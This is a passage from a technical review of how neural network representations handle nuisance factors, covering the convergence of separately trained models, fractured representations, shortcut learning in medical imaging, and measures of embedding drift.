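where $\epsilon_i$ is the output error on example $i$ multiplied by the unit's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't. A unit that starts out active for only one of the two clusters in a class therefore learns only from that cluster, and becomes more specialised. The slope of tanh is small where the unit already responds strongly, so the update gives more weight to the cluster with the weaker response. This evens out the responses within a class.

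The arrangement of the inputs also affected the hidden layer. When the clusters sat on the corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label, no straight line could separate the classes, and neither type of network organised its hidden layer by label. As Alleman and colleagues made the classes easier to separate, the tanh networks switched to organising by label almost immediately, whereas the ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept strong traces of the inputs. Noisier training data made the tanh networks behave more like the ReLU networks. Since ReLU and its smooth relatives are now standard, these results suggest that hidden layers will often keep distinctions the task doesn't need, although the detailed analysis covers only one hidden layer.

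### Do separately trained models converge?

If training favours certain representations, separately trained models should resemble each other more than the loss requires. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

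They tested it with 1,024 images and their captions. Vision models encoded the images and language models encoded the captions, and the main measure compared nearest neighbours. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ examples closest to example $i$ in model $A$, the overlap over $n$ examples is

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)\right|.$$

A score of 1 means that the models' neighbours match for every input. More capable language models had a higher overlap with vision models. The overlap bears indirectly on invariance, because captions rarely mention the camera or the subject's exact position in the frame. An image model whose neighbours match a text model's presumably groups pictures partly by content.

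In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. First, even unrelated representations have a positive score on CKA, a measure Huh and colleagues had also used, and with a fixed number of examples this baseline grows with the width of the models. Second, researchers commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score.

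Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then rescaled the real score $s$ against a threshold $\tau$, which only about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that focuses on short distances showed no agreement after correction. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian representation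 hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even when other layers have higher real scores. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and kept Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the corrected trend had the same sign as the original in all four families they tested. They therefore regard convergence in overall geometry as an open question.

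The trend in neighbour overlap isn't entirely reliable either. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Each of these families contains only a handful of models, so the correlations are rough.

The number of examples also affects the result. Koepke and colleagues had reported in 2026 that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger test sets. Shi and colleagues measured this with $k = 10$ and found that the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Part of the fall occurs because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are more similar to the original picture, so matching them requires finer distinctions. Chance overlap, $k/(n-1)$, fell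 even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so overlap relative to chance rose from about 2 times to about 14 times. When $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap was fairly stable. Vision and language models therefore seem to agree on broad groupings much more than on fine ones.

In 2026, You and colleagues offered evidence for agreement beyond immediate neighbours. They compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the examples with the smallest possible total link length. But such a tree always includes the link from each example to its nearest neighbour, and in Shi and colleagues' tests about 88 percent of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links.

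Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, argues that separately trained models share a geometry, but that their incompatible coordinates hide it. One method in the thesis describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, which makes vectors from different models comparable. The method works best when the models stretch their latent spaces in similar ways, because uneven stretching changes the angles.

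### Why two runs can stretch the space differently

A linear network, which has no activation functions, is simple enough to show where uneven stretching comes from. Shi and colleagues analyse a linear autoencoder, in which an encoder matrix $E$ compresses the input and a head $W$ reconstructs it. Take a single coordinate with unit variance, which the encoder multiplies by $e$ and the head multiplies by $w$. Reconstruction is perfect whenever $ew = 1$, whether $e$ is large or small. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ew)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

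$$\frac{de}{dt} = (1 - ew)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = (1 - ew)\,e.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2e$ and the second by $2w$ shows that $e^2$ and $w^2$ change at the same rate, so $e^2 - w^2$ stays constant. A run that starts at $e = 2$, $w = 1$ ends at $e = 1.82$, $w = 0.55$. A run that starts at $e = 1$, $w = 2$ ends at $e = 0.55$, $w = 1.82$. Both trained models reconstruct the input perfectly, but the first encoder stretches this coordinate 3.3 times as much as the second.

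If the network has two such coordinates, one for bird species and one for the camera, the random starting weights determine which contributes more to distances in the latent space, and no amount of training data would change that. For full matrices, the conserved quantity is $EE^\top - W^\top W$.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes this dependence. The penalty is smallest among pairs with the same product $ew$ when $e$ and $w$ are equal in size, so every run ends with the same scale. Starting from very small weights has almost the same effect, because $e^2 - w^2$ is then close to zero from the beginning.

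Shi and colleagues tested this by training many linear autoencoders and comparing them in pairs. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met their criteria for matching neighbours or distances. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably when each run had at least 4,096 examples. The theory only partly held for nonlinear image networks. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances in the coordinates that feed the output. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. The starting weights therefore seem to disturb neighbours less in these networks than in the linear ones.

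The choice of loss can have a similar effect. In an idealised model, Shi and colleagues prove that two common contrastive losses order distances the same way but produce different distances. But this doesn't explain why real vision and language models disagree. If it did, an order-preserving curve should relate one model's distances to the other's. In the median pair, the best such curve accounted for only about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than a straight line.

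### A skull with a disorderly interior

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that training can produce bad representations even when the outputs are right. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network computes the same thing separately in several places. It is entangled if properties that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the foliage.

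Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that took a pixel's coordinates $x$ and $y$ and its distance from the centre, and returned a colour. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the chosen networks' weights and wiring. The users had no fixed target, and one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

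Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form that computes the same function. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The resulting picture looks identical to the original.

Since the only inputs are pixel positions, one can draw a picture of each hidden unit's response to every possible input. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, the pictures show irregular patches with fine detail that doesn't resemble a skull, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it.

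The skull is nearly symmetrical, so replacing $x$ with $-x$ should hardly change the colour. The evolved network's hidden units are largely invariant to this reflection, whereas the trained network becomes nearly invariant only in its output. Both networks produce almost the same output for every possible input, so the loss does not determine whether the hidden units are invariant.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. Some weights in the evolved network controlled recognisable features, such as how wide the mouth opened or whether one eye winked, while varying any weight in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

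One possible objection is that individual units are the wrong axes to look at. For example, units that compute $x^2 + x$ and $x^2 - x$ are both asymmetrical, but their sum is symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the drawings along the main directions of variation and changed the weights together in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms, as a gap between representations that agree on observed data and representations that also agree under intervention.

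### From one picture to large models

The skull shows that a network can have perfect outputs and disorderly hidden layers, but there are reasons to doubt it is typical. The network was trained on every possible input, so it would have gained nothing from reusing one half of the skull to draw the other. A model that must handle new inputs may benefit from such reuse. The comparison also favours evolution, because the target was a picture that an orderly network had already produced.

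Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone, citing an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much larger networks than the originals when given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. They suspect that the order of learning matters more. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face, and later generations built on it. Krishnagopal provides some independent evidence that the path taken during training matters. Among small networks trained on the same task, those whose representations had taken a more roundabout path drifted more under further training and moved more when their weights changed slightly. The distance between the initial and final representations predicted neither effect.

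Later work shows that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and retrained it, and some of its hidden units became symmetrical. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units were more regular, while three standard pruning methods did not produce comparable order at the same size. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) obtained more regular hidden units by adding a term to the loss.

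Do and colleagues scored each network by changing its nonzero weights one at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped in shallower and deeper networks. The measure is imperfect because a weight with no effect on the picture also passes the test. But together with the drawings of the hidden units, the scores suggest that the disorder depends heavily on architecture.

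*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, which chose the parents, and describes the internal structure of one resulting skull as promising. It also notes that this skull differs from the original, and that evolution could change the network's wiring while gradient descent worked with a fixed network.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that more varied training data might force a network to reuse its computations, and they propose training one network on many skulls. The closest available result is discouraging, since Do and colleagues found that fitting three pictures with one network destroyed the regular structure their pruning had produced for single pictures. However, many skulls would have more in common than three different pictures do.

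For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests its arithmetic depended on the type of object, though three trials with one wording are weak evidence. More direct evidence comes from studies of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. They found that the network had learned many narrow rules for particular squares where a few general rules would have been enough.

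GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. It may have learned one general procedure for addition, or enough separate procedures to cover the common cases. We can't tell which from correct answers alone, as the two skulls show.

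## When training data force a model to respond to an irrelevant factor

In Krishnagopal's experiment with random numbers, the nuisance factors had no connection to the label, and training reduced the network's response to them. In real data, nuisance factors often correlate with the label. For example, a hospital may use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, so images from that machine show disease more often than images from the fixed one. The choice of machine doesn't cause lung disease, but it helps predict the diagnosis. Whether this correlation improves a model's predictions depends on what other information the image contains.

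### Informative and uninformative nuisance factors

Suppose every diseased lung has an unmistakable shadow and no healthy lung has one. Once a model has detected the shadow, knowing which machine took the image can't improve its prediction. The model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss whether or not its representation records the machine.

Now suppose that some shadows are faint, and that patients with faint shadows are split evenly between the two machines. Of these patients, 80 percent of those imaged on the portable machine have the disease, compared with 20 percent on the fixed one, so half have it overall. A model that ignores the machine can do no better than give them all a probability of 50 percent, for an average log-loss of 0.69. A model that takes the machine into account can reduce this to 0.50, so a model must respond to the machine to reach the lowest loss.

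Write $s$ for the signal (the shadow), $n$ for the nuisance factor (the machine) and $y$ for the label. The nuisance factor is uninformative if

$$I(n; y \mid s) = 0.$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much knowing $n$ lowers the best achievable log-loss when $s$ is already known. It is zero for the unmistakable shadows and 0.19 for the faint ones. Rajput calls the uninformative case "screening" and the informative case "direct influence". The influence is only statistical, since the machine doesn't cause the disease.

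### A lower bound on the encoder's response

Rajput proves that an informative nuisance factor sets a minimum on how far the representation must move. One dimension is enough to show how. Let

$$y = s + 0.3n + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a score for the severity of a disease, $n$ is the strength of a scanner artefact, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that no model can predict. The signal and the artefact are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error.

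The best possible prediction is $s + 0.3n$. The best prediction that ignores $n$ is $s$, which misses by an additional $0.3n$ and so adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the average squared error. A model with the lowest loss must therefore raise its prediction by 0.3 for each unit increase in $n$.

The head can amplify a small movement of the representation, but suppose that its slope is at most 1.5. Then the encoder must move the representation by at least 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 per unit of $n$. If we perturb $n$ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the embedding drift (the average squared distance the representation moves) is at least $0.1^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$. In general,

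$$D \geq \frac{\sigma^2 \rho^2}{L^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the perturbation, $\rho$ is the coefficient of the nuisance factor, and $L$ is the largest slope of the head.

The proof for many dimensions has the same steps. The best predictor has an average slope of $\rho$ along the nuisance direction. By the chain rule, this slope is the product of the head's gradient and the encoder's Jacobian in that direction. The head's gradient is at most $L$, so the Jacobian must be at least $\rho/L$ on average. More data or a larger network doesn't remove the bound, because neither changes $\rho$.

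### Lowering the bound without changing the predictions

Suppose an encoder outputs $s + 0.3n$ and a head passes this number on unchanged. The encoder's drift along $n$ is $0.1^2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0009$. Multiplying the encoder's output by 0.1 and the head's slope by 10 leaves every prediction the same but reduces the drift to 0.000009. This is below the 0.0004 calculated above, which no longer applies because the head's slope is now 10. Shrinking the encoder's output further and steepening the head to match can bring the drift as close to zero as one likes. *The Matching Principle*, a companion paper by Rajput, acknowledges this freedom to rescale in a footnote.

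The bound is therefore useful only if the head's slope is also limited. Rajput estimated this slope while training a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. The estimate rose from 0.49 after the first pass through the data to about 1.40 at the end, which by itself lowers the bound about eightfold.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes a linear relationship, Gaussian data, squared error and an optimal predictor. For other losses, Rajput argues qualitatively that an encoder that ignores $n$ can't be optimal if ignoring $n$ raises the lowest achievable loss, as with the faint shadows. This is sound, but it gives no reliable number for how far the representation must move. The paper's formula for cross-entropy uses $I(n; y \mid x)$, which is always zero because the full input $x$ determines $n$. The formula should use $I(n; y \mid s)$ instead.

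An early version of the paper claimed that encoders must respond to any feature that predicts the training labels. The claim is false for uninformative features, which the current version excludes.

The bound is also very loose. Rajput reports that it differs from the measured drift by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on the CIFAR-10 network. After removing the five strongest directions as signal, Rajput estimated the main nuisance directions from the gradients of the loss. The top nuisance direction accounted for 1.46 percent of the drift under random noise, and the top fifty together for 26 percent. So even with generous estimates, most of this network's drift was in directions the theorem doesn't cover.

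### What counts as a nuisance depends on deployment

The inequality treats $s$ and $n$ alike. The same argument shows that the encoder must move by at least 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 per unit of $s$, and nobody would call that a flaw. To call $n$ a nuisance is to predict that its relationship with the label will change where people use the model. The extra squared error at a new hospital depends on the coefficient of $n$ there:

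| Coefficient of n at the new hospital | Model that learned 0.3 | Model that ignores n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

As long as the coefficient stays above 0.15, the model that uses the artefact remains the better one.

One of Rajput's experiments wrongly treated a relevant factor as irrelevant. The task was to predict properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset, and the training added random noise to the positions of the atoms, even though these positions partly determine the properties. The ordinary model's average error was 61.9, compared with 23.7 when the noise was added to other features of the atoms instead.

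### Scanners and hip fractures

A hospital dataset shows how much a model can depend on such factors. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on 17,587 hip X-rays, of which 572 showed a fracture. The classifiers could identify the scanner model from the pixels with an AUC of 1.00, but a fracture with an AUC of only 0.78.

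The scanner and other records of hospital procedure, such as the department and the urgency of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image didn't improve this. So these factors were highly informative compared with what the classifier could detect in the bone.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested the image classifier on patients with and without fractures who were matched on other variables. Matching on patient characteristics, including age, sex and recent falls, reduced its AUC to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables reduced it to 0.52 (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The classifier had apparently learned to predict fractures almost entirely from the patient and hospital variables associated with them.

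They repeated the test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, whose AUC was 0.99 on both the ordinary and the matched test sets. They had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less strict. Still, a model that detects nearly every fracture has little to gain from information about the scanner. A nuisance factor that helps a weak encoder can therefore be almost useless to a strong one trained on similar data.

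Even when a correlation is reliable, a model's use of it can cause problems if the person reading the prediction already knows about it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines an image classifier's prediction with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The doctor would count some evidence twice, because the image classifier had already used it.

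### Shortcuts that add no information

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that works on its training data but fails under other conditions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists medical examples, including surgical marks on skin and chest drains in X-rays. A drain is a treatment, so a classifier that relies on drains may miss patients who have not yet been treated.

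*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can come to rely on a shortcut even when it adds no information about the label beyond what another feature provides. In the paper's example, the label is 1 or −1, and each input has 300 coordinates. One coordinate equals the label exactly, so a linear model could get every answer right from it alone. Another, the shortcut, is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90 percent of the training examples. The rest are random noise.

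They trained such a model on 1,000 examples with the standard log-loss. It classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40 percent on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time.

The reason is that gradient descent favours small weights. An example's margin is the model's score multiplied by the label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A model that uses only the exact coordinate needs a weight of 1 to reach that margin. The shortcut coordinate is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin on the 90 percent of examples where it has the right sign. The model can get the exceptions right by memorising their random noise, which doesn't help on new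 examples. Puli and colleagues prove that with few enough exceptions, enough noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut, the smallest weights depend more on the shortcut than on the exact coordinate.

Rajput's bound is zero here because the shortcut adds no information beyond the exact coordinate, yet the model still relies on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues consider Waterbirds a task of this kind, since the bird's body determines the label and the background is in principle redundant. They also show that a linear model with fewer coordinates than training examples must use only the exact coordinate if its margins are equal on all examples. Losses that favour equal margins reduced shortcut learning in their image and text experiments.

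### Encoders trained without labels

An encoder may respond strongly to a nuisance factor before anyone trains it to predict a diagnosis. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) examined 20 encoders for microscope images of tissue, most of them trained by self-supervised learning, which doesn't use diagnostic labels. On Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, a nearest-neighbour probe identified the medical centre with 91 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the encoder. Accuracy was 91 percent even with an encoder trained on everyday photographs.

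To find out which property dominated the distances, Grisi and colleagues compared two kinds of neighbour for each image. Let $a$ be the mean distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres, and $b$ the mean distance to the five nearest images of the other tissue type from the same centre. Their margin is

$$\frac{b - a}{b + a},$$

which is positive when tissue type counts for more than the centre. The median ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the encoders and was negative for seven of them. The encoder with the lowest median still allowed a probe to tell tumour from normal tissue with 97 percent accuracy.

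Grisi and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained linear heads on data with increasingly strong correlations between centre and diagnosis. The heads became less accurate as the correlation increased, and those on encoders with lower margins lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between an encoder's margin and how well its heads kept their accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when the test images came from new sources. Sensitivity that was harmless during pretraining can therefore become a shortcut when a head is trained on correlated data. Puli and colleagues' example suggests that this happens because a head needs only small weights to use a property that moves the representation a long way.

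### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to a problem related to shortcut learning. The same training procedure can produce models that have similar validation accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. For example, two X-ray classifiers could be equally accurate at the hospital where they were trained, even though only one responds to the scanner. Unlike the models in Sevetlidis's fibers, these two are different predictors, but finding out which one responds to the scanner requires images that break the usual link between scanner and diagnosis.

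Such pictures may be artificial. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated a change of scanner on chest X-rays. For every classifier, the simulated change shifted performance in the same direction as real images from the other scanner did.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual predictions depend on chance. For each combination of a medical dataset and a network architecture, the researchers trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiment, all but two of the 1,000 models had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of the best model in their group. Yet the share of test images on which a group's 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2 percent for one architecture on blood cells to 50 percent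 for another on breast ultrasound.

An image counts as a disagreement if even one of the 50 models gives a different prediction, so two randomly chosen models would disagree much less often. The study also doesn't identify what the models relied on, and some of the disagreement may reflect ambiguous images. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised the average accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 percent, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and overall agreement hardly changed.

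### One mechanism for several failures?

The early version of Rajput's paper derived several well-known weaknesses of image networks from the theorem, including adversarial examples, a preference for texture over shape, and fragility under corruptions such as blur. The current version describes the theorem as one contributing factor, which fits the evidence better.

Adversarial examples fit this case best. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Suppose the strength of such a pattern has a standard deviation of 0.01 across images, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that one standard deviation changes the best prediction by 0.3. The best predictor's slope is then 30 per unit of pixel value, so an invisible change of 0.02 moves the prediction by 0.6. If the head's slope is at most 1.5, the encoder must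 move by at least 20 per unit. A faint but informative pattern therefore forces a steep response. But networks can also be sensitive to patterns that don't help them predict the label, and the theorem doesn't determine how much of their vulnerability comes from each kind.

The early version predicted a texture bias proportional to the correlation between texture and label. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments contradict this, because their networks preferred shape to texture when both predicted the label equally well. If shape alone determines the label, texture is also uninformative and the bound is zero. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that the texture bias exists.

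Corruptions such as blur and sensor noise are the weakest match, because they usually affect all the classes in a training set about equally, if they occur there at all, and so carry no information about the label. The CIFAR-10 measurements also suggest this, since the top nuisance direction accounted for so little of the movement under random noise. In the same experiments, a network that Rajput trained to respond less to noise was also more accurate on clean images. Its training included noisy copies of the images, which may explain part of the gain, but the result would be surprising if most of the original network's sensitivity to noise had helped it predict the label.

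## Measuring how far a representation moves when the input changes

A network can look stable by one measure of sensitivity and unstable by another. Some measures track how the representation vector changes when the input changes. Others describe only how the vectors for a fixed set of inputs are arranged. People often rely on the second kind because it takes much less computation, but it can miss the sensitivity altogether.

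### Embedding drift and the Jacobian norm

The embedding drift in Rajput's lower bound is the average squared movement under random noise:

$$D(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the encoder and $\delta$ contains an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input coordinate. If the noise is small, the representation moves by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. Squaring this movement produces some terms that multiply two different noise values, but they average to zero because the values are independent. Each squared noise value averages to $\sigma^2$, which leaves

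$$D(\sigma) \approx \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is the sum of its squared entries. For the bird encoder in the first section, the Jacobian at a brightness of 1.5 has the entries 2, 0, 1 and 3, so its squared norm is 14. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 should produce a drift of 0.14. The exact drift is 0.1403 because this encoder squares the brightness.

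On a real network, the approximation can fail at noise levels that people commonly test. Under the approximation, doubling $\sigma$ should quadruple the drift, but when Rajput doubled it from 0.1 to 0.2 on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the drift rose only from 0.692 to 0.929. Another network, trained with encoder matching (a penalty on the distance between the representations of an image and a noisy copy), had a drift of 0.385 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.935 at $\sigma = 0.2$. So one network can drift much less than another at one noise level and about as much at a higher one.

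As the rescaled encoder in the previous section showed, drift also depends on the scale of the vectors.

Another limitation is that random noise changes each pixel independently, whereas a new camera might make every pixel slightly redder. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the camera's effect is one direction among 3,072 and contributes little to the average drift under random noise. An encoder can therefore have low average drift and still respond strongly to the camera. Measuring that response requires changing the camera, or simulating the change, and seeing how far the vector moves.

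### Equal totals, different directions

The Jacobian norm adds up the sensitivity in all directions, so it can't show which changes to the input cause the movement. Take two encoders that each have two inputs and two outputs, with the Jacobians

$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
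| Squared Frobenius norm | 9 | 8 |
| Squared movement per unit of the first input | 9 | 4 |
| Squared movement per unit of the second input | 0 | 4 |
| Jacobian effective rank | 1 | 2 |

The totals are similar, but if the second input is background brightness, encoder A is invariant to brightness and encoder B isn't. If the first input is background brightness, encoder A is more sensitive to it than encoder B.

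The last row of the table measures how evenly the sensitivity is spread. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, define the Jacobian effective rank as

$$\text{JER} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where the singular values $s_i$ are the factors by which the Jacobian stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. Encoder A responds to one direction and encoder B responds equally to two. The effective rank ignores scale, so multiplying the whole Jacobian by ten leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't identify the directions. An encoder that responded only to the second input would have an effective rank of 1, just like encoder A.

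Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, keep the information about direction. They average $J^\top J$ over a dataset to obtain a matrix $G$, and separate the total sensitivity (the trace of $G$) from its allocation ($G$ divided by its trace). All of encoder A's sensitivity is to the first input, while encoder B's is split equally between the two. $G$ can also be restricted to a chosen family of input changes, such as smooth distortions of an image. The result depends on the family, since a network stable under smooth distortions may still be sensitive to changes of colour.

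### The class-layout ratio

Rajput proposes a different kind of measure, the class-layout ratio, under the name Trajectory Deviation Index:

$$\text{TDI} = \frac{\text{mean distance between two examples of the same class}}{\text{mean distance between class centres}}.$$

A low ratio means that classes are compact compared with the distances between them. In the second section's toy example, encoder 2 places inputs A and B, which have the same label, 10 apart and the class centres 2 apart, so the ratio for such pairs is 5. For encoder 1, which drops the nuisance factor, the ratio is zero. Rescaling the whole representation changes drift but not this ratio.

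On unperturbed images, however, the ratio compares different photographs, not the same input before and after a change. Their vectors may be far apart because of the camera or because one shows a terrier and the other a greyhound. The ratio alone also can't show whether a change comes from its numerator or its denominator. When Rajput fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet with encoder matching, the ratio fell by 24 percent. But the mean distance within a class rose by 64 percent, so the class centres must have ended up more than twice as far apart as before.

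Classes can be separate even when the ratio is above 1. Suppose a representation has 500 coordinates, each coordinate varies within a class with a standard deviation of 1, and two class centres are 20 apart. Two examples of the same class are about 31.6 apart, so the ratio is about 1.6. Examples of different classes are about 37.4 apart, so an example's nearest neighbours nearly always belong to its own class.

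### Adversarial training and encoder matching on CIFAR-10

Rajput used the Jacobian norm and the class-layout ratio to compare small vision transformers trained in five ways on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses images whose pixels have been shifted slightly to increase the loss as much as possible. Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the output under small, deliberately chosen shifts. Training on noisy copies applies the ordinary task loss to each image and to a copy with random noise, and encoder matching adds its penalty to these losses.

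| Training | Jacobian norm | Class-layout ratio | Ratio with noise of 0.2 | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-only | 34.58 | 1.093 | 2.468 | 68 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 1.353 | 1.892 | 67 |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.01 | 1.276 | 2.037 | 79 |
| Noisy copies only | 13.09 | 1.074 | 1.646 | 79 |
| Encoder matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 1.305 | 80 |

The probes predict the class of clean images from the last transformer block. The Jacobian norm is estimated by changing 50 of the 3,072 input coordinates by 0.01 each and averaging the squared movement. Because this is not the full sum over all coordinates, the values are useful for comparing these networks with each other but not with networks in other studies.

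Adversarial training gave the smallest Jacobian norm but the worst class layout, so a small Jacobian doesn't guarantee compact, well-separated classes. The norm also doesn't adjust for the size of the vectors, so part of the decrease could come from smaller representations, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

Rajput argues that adversarial training suppresses sensitivity only in the direction of the attack, so that the remaining sensitivity is concentrated in other directions and damages the layout. If so, random noise, which includes those directions, should make the adversarially trained network's layout much worse. But that network's ratio rose much less under random noise than the task-only network's, and with noise of 0.1 it was already lower (1.461 compared with 1.584).

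The argument also relies on an index that divides the squared Jacobian norm by the squared response in one direction $w$:

$$\mathcal{A}(w) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|J\|_F^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Jw\|^2}.$$

The index is 1 when all the sensitivity lies along $w$. Adversarial training should make the index very large for the attacked direction, because suppressing the response to that direction makes the denominator small. Rajput instead predicts that training drives the index towards 1.

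Task-only training is not a fair baseline for encoder matching, because the task-only network classified only about 70 percent of clean images correctly, compared with about 80 percent for the network trained with matching. The network trained on noisy copies without the matching penalty was also about 80 percent accurate. Compared with that network, matching reduced the Jacobian norm from 13.09 to 8.08 and the class-layout ratio from 1.074 to 0.904, but it didn't make the classifier more robust to noise. With noise of 0.1, accuracy was 74.2 percent with the penalty and 74.4 percent without it.

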